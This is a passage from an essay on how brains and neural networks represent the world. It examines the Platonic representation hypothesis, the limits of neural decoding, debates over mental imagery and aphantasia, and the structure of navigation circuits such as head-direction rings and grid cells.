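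Later work has weakened the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found something like a statistical version of Newman's problem. On several common measures, networks with more units per layer look more similar even when their activations are random and unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match.

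To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions, so that a picture of a dog might go with a description of a bridge, and counted only the similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs typically produced. One standard measure of overall structure had a correlation of 0.86 with the language network's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. For shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

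Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 items, a picture of a car may have few good matches, so both networks match it to the same ones. In a larger collection, the image network might pair it with cars in the same pose, while the language network pairs its caption with others that name the same model of car. When the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million items, the two networks went from sharing 13.5 per cent of the ten nearest neighbours to sharing 0.8 per cent. That is still far above chance, but pairs of networks that both handled images, or both handled text, still shared between 35 and 62 per cent in large collections.

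Agreement between image and language networks did not fall when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours. The two kinds of network apparently share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement at first, but the gain levelled off by about 250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't explain all of the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues say that successes like Schnaus's come from restricted settings and do not scale to realistic collections of images and text.

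*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming". Part of the disagreement is about what convergence means. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the hypothesis is about the strongest kind of agreement between networks, but its evidence comes from shared neighbours, one of the weakest kinds. This matters for meaning because a weaker match generally allows more pairings.

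### Translating between codes without a key

The most impressive evidence that structure can identify contents comes from networks that all process text. An *embedding model* turns a passage into a list of numbers, often 768 of them, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. But two models may give the same passage completely different numbers.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a program called vec2vec to translate between such models. They trained it on a million lists from one model and a million from another, with no passage in both sets. The training imposed three main requirements. A second network should be unable to tell translated lists from genuine ones. Translating a list into the other code and back should return the original. Lists that were similar before translation should still be similar afterwards.

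Jha and colleagues then tested the program on new passages in batches of 8,192. The translation was closer to the right passage than to any other in the batch 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of models. When the models had unrelated designs, methods that tried to match the two sets of lists directly got almost none right, even though they had the advantage of working with the same passages in both codes.

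This result is a good answer to the worry that any structure can match any other. Newman's trick is to define a relation to fit a pairing already chosen, so the relation can't be used to predict new cases. But the translations worked for passages not used in training, so the two codes share a distinctive structure.

The method is less reliable than its best scores suggest. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1 to 100 per cent, depending on the models. For translations to or from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, it ranged from 0 to 72 per cent. In a test with unrelated models, only 3 of 15 training runs succeeded, and Jha and colleagues generally reported the best of several runs. The program also needed a lot of data. In one experiment, its accuracy was 81 per cent with 50,000 lists from the first model, but only 1 per cent with 10,000. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) addresses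 the same problem with simpler, linear transformations.

The researchers also knew at the start that both codes represented English text, and they could run the second model on any passage they liked. Vec2vec therefore translated an unknown code into one they could already connect with words. This is like deciphering a lost script by matching it with a known language, which is impressive but does not explain how the known language got its meaning.

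Landau and Keren (2026) raise a similar objection to the Platonic hypothesis in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. They argue that agreement between networks doesn't solve the disjunction problem. If a horse in bad light triggers the "dog" state in two networks, the networks agree, but they may only be making the same mistake. Landau and Keren think that finding out whether it is a mistake requires studying what the state does within each network.

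Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share a lot of structure but reject the Platonic explanation. People on Earth produced all the training data, so the shared structure may reflect human brains, cultures and surroundings rather than reality in general.

### What would settle the question

Newman's proof settles part of the question by showing that bare structure cannot fix a meaning, and that no structure, however rich, can distinguish between two sets of things that both have it. Better alignment between networks would not change this.

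It is still unclear how often the second problem arises in practice. In the alignment studies, researchers chose which two systems to compare. A harder test would give a program one unknown code and several candidate subjects, such as news stories, melodies and street plans, without saying which was right. If the program reliably chose the correct subject even as more candidates were added, real structures would be distinctive enough to fix a meaning with very little help from causes or use.

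The other open question is whether likeness contributes anything beyond what causes and use contribute. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski predict that distorting a rat's inner map would make the rat worse at finding food, which suggests a test. An experimenter could scramble the relations among the rat's place cells while leaving each cell's response to its own place intact. If the rat could still find shortcuts it had never taken, its success would not depend on the likeness.

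## Whether decodability is too easy to find to show a meaning

Newman could match any two sets of the same size because he was free to define the relation after choosing the pairing. A researcher who is free to choose any decoder has a similar advantage. When someone looks at a face, the signals leaving the eyes already contain all the information about it that the visual cortex will get from them, including whose face it is. A powerful enough decoder could therefore identify the person from the retina alone, or from any later stage that still had the information. If decodability were enough for representation, the retina would represent the person's identity.

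### What processing cannot add

A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes this exact. It concerns *mutual information*, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *H*(*X*) be the uncertainty about *X*, in bits, and let *H*(*X* | *Y*) be the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows *Y*. The mutual information is the difference:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*).

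Now suppose that *X* affects *Y* and *Y* affects *Z*, and that *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*. Then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

Processing a signal can preserve or lose information about its source, but cannot add any. Suppose a viewer sees one of eight people, each equally likely, so there are 3 bits of uncertainty about who it is. If the light is so bad that the signals from the eyes only narrow the eight down to two, those signals carry 2 bits, and no processing in the cortex can increase that. A guess between the two will be right only half the time. Memory might help, for instance if the viewer knows that one of the two is abroad, but that information does not come from the signals.

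The visual cortex can still improve the format of visual information. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) gives an example from recordings of macaques looking at objects on varied backgrounds. A *linear decoder*, which can only take a weighted sum of its inputs, recovered an object's size and position better from area V4 than from the image's pixels, and better still from the inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area. The pixels contain all the information the monkey could get from the image, so the improvement must come from the format.

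The rest of a person's brain is a decoder that can extract faces from retinal signals. Baker and colleagues remark that one could therefore say a person's retina represents objects for that person but not for an eavesdropper with less computing power, just as an encrypted file represents its contents only for people with the key. "Decodable" is then an incomplete description unless we specify the decoder. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines decodability as a property of a representation together with a family of decoders and a permitted error.

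### Two neurons and an apple

An example with two neurons shows how much the choice of decoder matters. Suppose exactly one of neurons A and B fires when an animal looks at a ripe apple, and either both fire or neither does when it looks at an unripe one. Suppose also that all four firing patterns are equally common.

A decoder that checks whether the two neurons differ is always right. A linear decoder multiplies A's activity (0 or 1) by a weight *a*, multiplies B's by a weight *b*, and answers "ripe" if the sum is greater than a threshold *t*. To be right every time, it would have to meet four conditions:

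| Neuron A | Neuron B | Apple | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | unripe | 0 ≤ *t* |
| firing | silent | ripe | *a* > *t* |
| silent | firing | ripe | *b* > *t* |
| firing | firing | unripe | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

No weights meet these conditions. The second and third imply that *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* is greater than *t*, which contradicts the fourth. A linear decoder can do no better than answer "ripe" whenever at least one neuron fires, which is right three times out of four.

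A third neuron, C, solves the problem if it fires only when A and B both fire. The sum A + B − 2C is then 1 for every ripe apple and 0 for every unripe one. C changes the format of the information without adding any, because whether C fires depends only on A and B.

### The linear decoder as a stand-in for a neuron

Researchers have good reason to care about this difference, because in the simplest standard model a neuron is itself a linear decoder. It adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. If such a decoder can find ripeness in a group of cells, one further cell with the right connections could find it too. Neuroscientists often call such information "explicit", as Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (2018). Restricting the decoder to linear operations also stops it from doing the brain's work. A program that picks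 out faces from retinal signals has to solve face recognition itself, so its success shows little about the retina.

But linear decoders are only assumed to match what cells downstream can read, and in some ways they are too strict. The simple model neuron cannot detect when exactly one of two inputs is active, as *Contribution of sublinear and supralinear dendritic integration to neuronal computations* confirms, but real neurons may be able to. Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded from the dendrites of human cortical neurons, the branches that receive most of a neuron's inputs. They found electrical pulses that were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them and shrank as the input grew stronger. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, their computer model showed that such a dendrite could respond to either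 of two inputs but not to both together. If the model is right, a single dendrite could read ripeness directly from A and B. Even if no single cell could, several layers of cells could.

The assumption can also be too generous, because a researcher's decoder can draw on an entire brain area, whereas a cell has access only to the cells that connect to it. de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, give the example of the first two visual areas of the cortex, V1 and V2. Decoders often combine measurements from the whole of V1, but each cell in V2 receives signals from only a small region of it, so there may be no cell in V2 that can read what the decoder reads.

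### Rocks and walls

Two famous arguments suggest that if any decoder is allowed, a great deal can be decoded even from a rock. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. For example, a beacon might alternate between one minute on and one minute off, while a rock warming in the sun is at 15.0, 15.1, 15.2 and 15.3 degrees at four successive minutes. If "on" means 15.0 or 15.2 and "off" means 15.1 or 15.3, the rock goes through the same sequence as the beacon. With a long enough list of temperatures, it could go through the steps of a chess program.

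In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He thought it contained so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. Searle concluded that whether an object computes depends on an observer's interpretation, and that computation is not a physical feature of anything.

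The usual reply is that the match covers only what happened, and a computation also involves what would have happened otherwise. If the typist had pressed K instead of J, a computer running WordStar would have displayed a K. Nothing in the wall would have changed correspondingly. David Chalmers showed that this requirement is not quite enough, because a rock fitted with a clock and a dial could meet it for simple machines that take no input. He therefore added a condition on causal structure. A word processor stores the letters of a document in separate places, and pressing a key changes one of them without changing the others. To run WordStar, a wall would need separate parts that affected one another in the same pattern, and there is no reason to expect it to have them.

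Searle accepted that a stricter definition could exclude the wall, but denied that this would make computation independent of observers, because somebody would still have to treat physical states as symbols. The replies seem to me to answer the claim that anything computes everything. They do not explain what a computation is about, since the same program could add up apples or votes.

The rock also shows what is wrong with an unrestricted decoder. All the information about the beacon is in the list that pairs temperatures with "on" and "off". Someone who made the list from the first four minutes could not use it to decode the fifth, when the rock reaches a temperature not on the list. This is why neuroscientists test their decoders on recordings they did not use for training. A decoder that passes this test uses a real regularity in the brain, but it is harder to establish whether the brain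 uses that regularity too.

### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argue in *Decoding the Brain* (2017) that many studies answer this question too quickly. They criticise what they call the *decoder's dictum*, the principle that if researchers can decode information from neural activity, they have strong evidence that the activity represents it. The reasoning behind the dictum is plausible. If the brain uses a code, something in the brain must be able to decode it. Linear classifiers, decoders that sort patterns into categories, work roughly as neurons do, so whatever they can extract is probably in a format that the brain can use.

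A classifier will use any difference that helps it, whether or not the brain uses it too, and this weakens the case for inferring meaning from decodability. Ritchie and colleagues call classifiers "greedy" for this reason. Their main example comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, typically more than two millimetres across. Cells in V1 respond to edges at particular angles, and cells that prefer the same angle sit together in columns. The columns are too fine for voxels to separate, but a classifier can still tell from a scan of V1 which way a striped pattern is tilted. Researchers disagree about why. Voxels might contain slightly more cells that prefer one angle than another, V1 might have a large-scale bias across its surface, or the classifier might be picking up activity caused by the outer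 edge of the pattern. V1 does represent orientation, but the scanner may be detecting it through a side effect.

Decoding accuracy can be a misleading guide to how the cells in a brain region respond. Most cells in area MT respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half do in V1, which is earlier in the visual pathway. Yet in one fMRI study, a classifier identified motion correctly 86 per cent of the time from V1 and only 65 per cent from MT. A later study found that the early visual areas, but not MT, have a bias in how they respond to direction, which appears to explain the difference. Failures to decode can mislead too. Julien Dubois and colleagues could not decode which face a monkey was seeing from fMRI scans of a region whose individual cells clearly distinguished one face from another.

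Many of these examples depend on the coarseness of fMRI. Recording from individual neurons would avoid some of these problems, but not all, because the researcher would still be choosing the decoder's weights. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* proves the general point with a simple construction in which a decoder recovers a property perfectly from one component of a representation, although changing that property would make no difference to the system's output.

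Ritchie and colleagues conclude that the dictum is false, which is fair if the dictum means that decoding is strong evidence of representation. Successful decoding raises the probability that an area represents something, since an area that represented it in a linear format would usually pass the test. But areas that merely carry the information often pass too, so passing does little to distinguish representing information from merely carrying it. Ritchie and colleagues accept that decoding can support a claim about representation when combined with other evidence.

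### Right and wrong answers

Comparing a decoder's performance with a person's is one way to find out which information the brain uses. In 2007, Mark Williams, Sabine Dang and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people who were judging which of three categories a shape belonged to. A classifier could identify the category from activity in either the early visual areas or the lateral occipital complex, a later region that responds to objects. Using the early areas, it succeeded whether or not the person answered correctly, but using the later region, it succeeded only when they did.

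People were therefore making mistakes while their early visual areas still contained decodable information about the right answer. This is good evidence that this information was not enough for a correct judgement. But the brain may still have used it, because the later region gets its information about the shape from the early areas, and the mistakes may have arisen along the way. The result also doesn't prove that the pattern in the later region caused the answers, since a lapse of attention could have weakened the pattern and separately led to a mistake. De-Wit and colleagues also ask which part of the brain could gather signals from the whole later region, as the classifier did.

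### Decoding sentences

Even when the brain does use what a decoder finds, the decoder may not reveal what the activity is for. Gauthier and Ivanova (2018), in *Does the brain represent words?*, demonstrated this with fMRI scans of people reading 384 sentences. An earlier study had used the scans to predict embeddings (lists of numbers) for the words and described this as decoding linguistic meaning. Gauthier and Ivanova repeated the exercise with seven models built for different purposes, such as translating English into French, matching captions to pictures, and judging whether one sentence followed from another.

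For each model, they trained a linear decoder to predict the model's list of numbers for a sentence from a brain scan of a person reading that sentence. They then ranked all 384 sentences by how close their lists were to the prediction. Guessing would put the right sentence at about position 192 on average, and the best decoders put it at about 100. Six of the seven models beat chance, all but one that judged whether a text expressed positive or negative feelings. The four best models did about equally well, although they had learned different tasks.

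The results don't imply that the readers were silently translating into French. Gauthier and Ivanova found that they could often predict one model's numbers from another's, so the decoders were probably picking up something the models had in common. That could be meaning, but grammar or relations between general and specific words would also fit the results. The decoders were also a long way from reading anyone's thoughts, as their average rank of 100 shows.

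The same difficulty affects claims about format. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation in which the simulated brain used binary numbers, where five is 101, but the decoding method described numbers by their decimal digits. Decoding still succeeded because a systematic rule connects the two notations. A researcher who got the same results from a real brain might have concluded that it represented numbers in decimal.

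Gauthier and Ivanova recommend testing models that specify both a task and the mechanisms that produce and use a representation. They cite a 2008 study by Kendrick Kay and colleagues, who predicted activity in the visual cortex with a model based on filters that early visual areas were already thought to apply. The model's success supported a claim about how the brain produces the activity, not only that the activity is related to pictures.

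### Sensitivity, specificity and function

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate several questions that a single decoding score runs together. They too use the ripeness of an apple as an example. Let *s* be a feature of the world and *r* a neural response. Then

sensitivity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*),

specificity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*r*).

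Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Specificity is the share of the response's own variation that the feature accounts for. In the two-neuron example, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about ripeness, and the response removes all of it, so the sensitivity is 1. But the neurons have four equally common patterns, which amount to 2 bits of variation. Ripeness accounts for half of that, so the specificity is ½. A later neuron that fired for ripe apples and never for unripe ones would score 1 on both.

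Decoding mainly measures sensitivity. By the data-processing inequality, sensitivity to a feature of the image cannot increase from one stage of vision to the next, so sensitivity cannot explain why a face-selective area seems a better candidate than the retina for representing faces. Specificity and *invariance* can both increase. Invariance is high if the response stays the same when other features change and the feature of interest does not. If every ripe apple in an experiment is red, a response to redness will look like a response to ripeness. Showing the animal some ripe green apples would separate the two. However, low specificity does not rule out representation, since a group of cells can represent several features at once.

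None of these measures shows whether the brain uses the response, which Pohl and colleagues call *functionality*. They say the best evidence for it comes from changing the response directly. In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated cells in area MT while monkeys judged which way a display was moving. Stimulating cells that responded most to a certain direction made the monkeys more likely to report that direction. Damage to MT also impairs monkeys' perception of motion. MT is therefore a much better candidate than V1 for where the brain represents motion for these judgements, although the fMRI classifier did better with V1.

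### The case for decoding

Defenders of decoding can accept most of this. Kriegeskorte and Douglas say that decoding reveals the products of the brain's computations and not the process, but they think it can still reveal a good deal about format if researchers choose the test carefully. A linear decoder trained to distinguish one photograph of a cat from one of a dog should succeed with signals from almost any visual area, including the retina, because the two pictures differ in many ways. If the decoder is trained on some cats and dogs and tested on others, it should fail with signals from the retina, where responses to the two kinds of animal are thoroughly mixed. An area that passes this second test must group different cats together in some way. Researchers could then test the same decoder on artificial images that have only a cat's ears or eyes, to find out which features the area relies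 on.

Onoo and colleagues defend decoding differently, by pointing out that decoders trained on ordinary perception have also recovered what people see in illusions, imagery and dreams. What is decoded in these cases cannot simply be the stimulus, so it seems to be something closer to the person's experience. This rules out the explanation that the activity is only a leftover copy of the input, though it does not prove that the brain uses the activity as the decoder does.

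Ritchie and colleagues also suggest linking decoding to behaviour. A linear classifier draws a boundary between two categories of brain pattern. If the brain makes the judgement in a similar way, people should respond faster when the pattern is farther from the boundary, because the case is clearer. Two studies of how people categorise objects found this. The result connects the arrangement of the patterns to behaviour, which an accuracy score alone does not, though it does not prove that the boundary exists in the brain.

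For some purposes, it does not matter whether the brain uses the decoded information, because the experimenter is the intended receiver, as de-Wit and colleagues put it. A prosthetic arm only has to move as its wearer intends, and a doctor who scans an unresponsive patient only needs to know whether the patient is conscious.

### Testing the claim about motion

The disagreement between scanner and electrode results suggests how to settle, for example, whether the V1 pattern from which a classifier decodes motion represents the direction of motion for the rest of the brain. The first step would be to vary the display's speed, contrast and outline to check that the classifier is responding to direction. De-Wit and colleagues suggest then testing whether the classifier's output for V1 predicts what happens next in MT better than V1's overall level of activity does.

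The decisive test would be to change the pattern of activity in V1 so that the classifier returned "left" instead of "right", while keeping the display and the total activity the same. If MT and the animal's judgement did not change, the classifier would have been relying on something that the brain does not use for this task. If the animal now reported leftward motion, however it had to respond, it would be hard to deny that the pattern had misrepresented the display to the rest of the brain. Nobody can yet make such a precise change across the whole of V1, but Salzman's team did a cruder version of the same test by stimulating a small group of cells in MT.

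## Whether brains contain pictures, maps or codes

Even if changing the pattern in V1 changed what an animal saw, we would not know whether the pattern worked as a picture of the display or as an arbitrary code for it. Psychologists argued about this question long before anyone could decode a brain scan. They mainly studied mental images, which seem more like pictures than other thoughts do, and measured how long people took to use them.

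### Rotating and scanning mental images

In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of objects made of cubes and asked whether each pair showed the same object from different angles or an object and its mirror image. When the objects were the same, response time rose steadily with the angle between them, from about one second at 0 degrees to more than four seconds at 180 degrees. People seemed to be turning one object in their heads at about 60 degrees a second. Rotations in depth took no longer than rotations in the plane of the page.

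Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) describe an experiment in which people memorised a map of an imaginary island with seven landmarks. They pictured the map, focused on one landmark and then heard a word. If the word named another landmark, they scanned across the image to it and pressed a button when they reached it. The farther apart the two landmarks were on the map, the longer the scan took.

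In another experiment, people pictured a cat and looked for one of its features. They found its head faster than its claws because the head is larger. When nobody asked them to use an image, they were faster to confirm that a cat has claws than that it has a head, because people associate claws more strongly with cats.

Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that mental images are "quasi-pictorial", meaning that each part of an image represents a part of the object, as the back of an imagined car represents the back of the car. Phrases don't work this way, since "my" is part of "my car" but doesn't stand for any part of the car. Kosslyn and colleagues compared an image to a display that a computer generates from stored data.

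Zenon Pylyshyn, the main critic of this view, replied that the times reflect what people know about seeing. People asked to imagine looking from the hut to a distant tree know that a longer journey takes longer, so they allow more time for it. Similarly, when people imagine placing a yellow filter over a blue one, the colour they imagine depends on what they believe about filters, not on how the brain stores images. In experiments Pylyshyn reported in 1981, people pictured a memorised map and gave the direction from one place to another without imagining the journey. The distance between the places did not affect how long they took.

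Kosslyn and colleagues had a similar result but drew a different conclusion. A control group also pictured the island, but only had to say whether the named object was on it and did not have to consult the image. Distance did not affect their response times. Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that the delays came from using the image, not from a more abstract record behind it. But Pylyshyn would also expect this result, because the control group had no reason to simulate a journey. His explanation is less convincing for Shepard and Metzler's experiment, where people only had to compare two objects, though they might have chosen to simulate a rotation to do so.

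Timing alone may not settle the matter. In a commentary on Kosslyn and colleagues, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird pointed out that a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that works on strings of symbols, can carry out any procedure that a psychological theory specifies precisely. A critic of images can therefore always find some system of symbols that produces the same times.

### Hinton's imagery without arrays

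In another commentary, "Imagery without arrays", Geoffrey Hinton, who later became famous for work on neural networks, proposed that people form mental images without an array, which is a grid of cells like the pixels on a screen. Instead, they use a *structural description*, a network whose nodes stand for objects and their parts and whose links specify how the parts are arranged in three dimensions. In his account, to imagine an object from a certain viewpoint, the brain adds numbers to this network that specify where each part is relative to the viewer. Mental rotation consists of gradually changing some of these numbers. This works as easily in depth as in the plane, whereas a flat array has no simple way to turn an object and reveal its far side.

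Hinton could also explain why people zoom in on a small image to find a detail. Suppose the numbers are slightly inaccurate, so the distance between two parts is typically wrong by 1 unit. If the parts are 2 units apart, the error is half the distance, but if the person imagines the object ten times larger, it is only a twentieth.

Hinton's best evidence is an experiment that readers can try. It involves imagining an upright equilateral triangle and a second one of the same size, upside down, with its tip on the middle of the first one's base. People who then look for parallelograms often find the small diamond in the middle but have trouble finding the two large ones, which are much easier to see in a drawing. If the image were a drawing in the head, people should be able to divide it up in new ways. Hinton thought they struggle because they have stored a description in terms of triangles.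 However, people can reinterpret simple images. Most can imagine an N on its side and notice that it has become a Z.

Hinton's theory isn't a pure code theory, because the description has a structural resemblance to the object. The numbers for two parts are similar when the parts are close together. Unlike a picture, though, the description leaves out any region of the scene that no one has described.

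### A pattern on a monkey's brain

In 1982, Roger Tootell and colleagues found activity in a monkey's brain that does look like a picture. They gave the monkey a radioactive form of sugar, which active cells absorb, and showed it a flickering pattern of rings and spokes. Afterwards they flattened V1 and placed it against photographic film. The rings and spokes appeared on the film, stretched but easy to recognise.

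The stretching is systematic. In *Neural Representations Observed*, Thomson and Piccinini (2018) explain that a disproportionate share of V1 serves the centre of gaze, so two shapes side by side there can be quite far apart on the cortex. But neighbouring points in the scene still activate neighbouring points in V1, a real physical likeness that early critics of the likeness view would hardly have expected.

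The pattern need not be a picture for the monkey. Tootell's team saw the rings by looking at the film, but nothing in the monkey looks at V1. Cells elsewhere in the brain receive V1's signals through their connections, and a signal does not indicate where in V1 the sending cell is. If a surgeon could shuffle the cells of V1 while stretching their connections, every cell would keep the same inputs and outputs. The film would then show a meaningless scatter, but the monkey would see exactly as before, provided the longer connections caused no delays. In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, the philosopher Marco Facchin makes this argument about the cortex's maps of the body's surface.

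The layout may exist mainly to save wiring. Cells that respond to neighbouring points often need to influence one another, for instance to detect an edge, and short connections use less material and are faster. If so, the brain does use relations that match the scene, but what matters is which cells influence each other, not how far apart they are on the cortex. Similarly, the entries of a computer array can be anywhere in the memory chips, and two of them count as neighbours because the program steps from one to the next.

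It is also unclear whether mental images depend on this map. Kosslyn and colleagues asked people to imagine walking towards an object until it seemed to overflow the mind's eye, and used their answers to estimate how wide an image can be. Martha Farah and colleagues gave a similar test to a woman before and after surgeons removed the visual cortex on one side of her brain. Her images became narrower but not shorter, as we would expect if images form on the map and she had lost half of it. Pylyshyn could reply that she knew her field of vision had narrowed and imagined things accordingly. Some people blinded by damage to V1 still report vivid images, so V1 can't be the only place where images form.

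### Decoding what people imagine

Brain scans allow imagining and seeing to be compared more directly. In *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement*, classifiers used activity in V1 to tell two striped patterns apart. They were right 92 per cent of the time when people saw the patterns and 67 per cent when people imagined them, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

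A harder test is to train a classifier on brain activity from seeing and then use it on activity from imagining. If this *cross-decoding* works, the two kinds of activity must have something in common. *Multivariate cross-classification* describes an early success by Mark Stokes and colleagues. They trained a classifier on activity in the lateral occipital complex of people looking at an X or an O, and it could then identify which letter people were imagining.

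People with aphantasia say they cannot form mental images voluntarily. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, scanned a group of them while they looked at coloured, striped patches on one side of the visual field and while they tried to imagine those patches. Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia*, reports that the study included 14 people with aphantasia and 18 with ordinary imagery. The researchers tested people's imagery as well as asking about it. Imagining a pattern usually makes people more likely to see it when each eye is then shown a different pattern, but imagining a pattern had little or no effect on what the people with aphantasia saw.

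A classifier trained on attempts to imagine the patterns could identify, equally well in both groups, which pattern a person was trying to imagine. In people with ordinary imagery, a classifier trained on imagining also worked on seeing, and vice versa, but in people with aphantasia neither kind of transfer worked. Signals from the left of the visual field normally go to the right half of V1, and ordinary imagery followed the same rule. When people with aphantasia tried to imagine a patch on the left, however, the left half responded more strongly. The same team had reported in *Reliable and predictive non-perceptual representations in primary visual cortex* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) that when people with aphantasia look at something, the response is on the usual side, so their brains are not simply wired the other way round.

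UNSW, one of the universities involved, said in its announcement, *Mind blindness decoded* (2025), that any images the people with aphantasia produce remain unconscious. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) object in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* that activity without the pattern found in perception shouldn't count as imagery. I think they are right that the word "image" goes beyond the evidence. The classifier may have picked up where people directed their attention or what they were saying to themselves. Areas involved in language and hearing were more active in the people with aphantasia, and without eye-tracking the researchers could not rule out small eye movements.

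Another experiment shows that a decodable signal in visual cortex need have little to do with pictures. In *Decoding Sound and Imagery Content in Early Visual Cortex*, blindfolded people listened to birdsong, traffic or a crowd talking. A classifier identified the sound from activity in their early visual areas about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Inferring from this that the cortex contained a picture of traffic would be an especially implausible use of the decoder's dictum.

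Later studies did find transfer in aphantasia, though with different tasks or brain areas. *Decoding hierarchical visual feature representations in mental imagery of aphantasics* (Horikawa, 2025) trained decoders on brain activity recorded while people looked at pictures of objects. The decoders then identified the kinds of objects that people with aphantasia were trying to imagine almost as well as they did for other people. *Aphantasia* (Hong and Yoon, 2026) decoded the tilt of seen, remembered and imagined stripes from the early visual cortex of three people with aphantasia. The paper calls the imagined patterns "sensory-like", but successful decoding within each condition does not by itself show that the patterns matched across conditions.

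Tian, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating internal representations underlying knowing and experiencing*, may help to explain the disagreement. People with and without mental imagery saw two pictures, then a number indicating which one to visualise. In both groups, a classifier trained on brain activity during seeing could tell from higher visual areas whether the picture to be visualised showed an animal or a large object. Tian's team then compared the similarities among brain patterns with those in CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. In a region on the left side of the brain, the patterns matched the image network and were linked to having imagery. In several other regions, they matched the text network in both groups. Some of the classifier's transfer from seeing to visualising may therefore come from knowledge about the objects, since a cat is more like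 a dog than like a table whether one is seeing it or only thinking about it.

None of these results settles whether ordinary mental images are pictures. When a decoder trained on seeing also works on imagining, the two share part of a format, but that format could still be a code. One compact disc player can read many discs because they all use the same code. The failure of transfer in V1 shows only that people with aphantasia use a different format there, or use V1 differently, when they try to imagine something.

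People with aphantasia do well on many tasks that were thought to require imagery. Phillips (2025) suggests in *Aphantasia reimagined* that they cannot imagine how things look but can imagine where things are. If this is right, they have something like a map without a picture, and Hinton's structural descriptions would fit their case well.

### Rings and doughnuts

The clearest cases of likeness in brains come from navigation. A fruit fly has a ring-shaped structure in the middle of its brain called the ellipsoid body. *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* describes how Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded from cells that divide the ring into 16 wedges. They held a fly's head still while it walked on a floating ball, and its steps moved the scene on the screens around it. At certain headings, the cells in five or six neighbouring wedges became active together. This bump of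 activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. *Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies* explains that the bump persists in the dark and still moves with the fly's turns.

The fly also uses the ring. In 2019, Jonathan Green and colleagues moved the bump artificially, and flies that had been walking straight turned in a way that brought it back. *Coordination through Inhibition* found that disrupting the circuits that hold the bump in place or move it impairs flies' memory for direction.

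The ring physically resembles the circle of directions around the fly, but no wedge permanently stands for north. The bump's position relative to the scene varies between flies and from trial to trial. Cope, Sabo and colleagues (2017), in *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion*, note that a scene covering only 270 degrees was spread over the whole ring, so a quarter-turn in the scene would take up a third of the ring. As with the eight compass directions discussed earlier, structure alone does not determine which part stands for which direction, so the fly uses what it sees to set them.

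The physical roundness is probably not essential either. Some other insects have an ellipsoid body that is not a ring, and insects that navigate by polarised light use similar mechanisms to track direction. The bump depends on each group of cells influencing the next, and the last influencing the first.

Mammals have head-direction cells, each of which fires most when the animal's head points in a particular direction. According to *Online learning for orientation estimation during translation*, the leading theories arrange these cells in a ring, but the ring is theoretical and nobody has established the detailed wiring. Researchers see a ring only when they compare the cells' activity at different moments. Suppose four cells prefer north, east, south and west. Their firing rates might be (10, 5, 0, 5) when the animal faces north, (5, 10, 5, 0) for east, (0, 5, 10, 5) for south and (5, 0,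 5, 10) for west. If we measure differences as we did for the four towns, states for neighbouring directions differ by 10 and states for opposite directions by about 14. As the animal turns, the state of its cells goes round a loop, wherever the cells are in the brain. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* found the same circular pattern in mice during deep sleep, when their heads weren't turning.

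Grid cells help to keep track of position. Each one fires at many places, spaced in a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. The cells come in groups called modules, within which all the patterns have the same spacing and angle but are shifted relative to one another. If a rat runs far enough in one direction, the activity of the whole module returns to its starting state, and the same happens in a second direction at 60 degrees to the first. The module's possible states therefore form a rhombus whose opposite sides join up. Joining one pair of sides makes a tube, and joining the tube's ends makes a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut.

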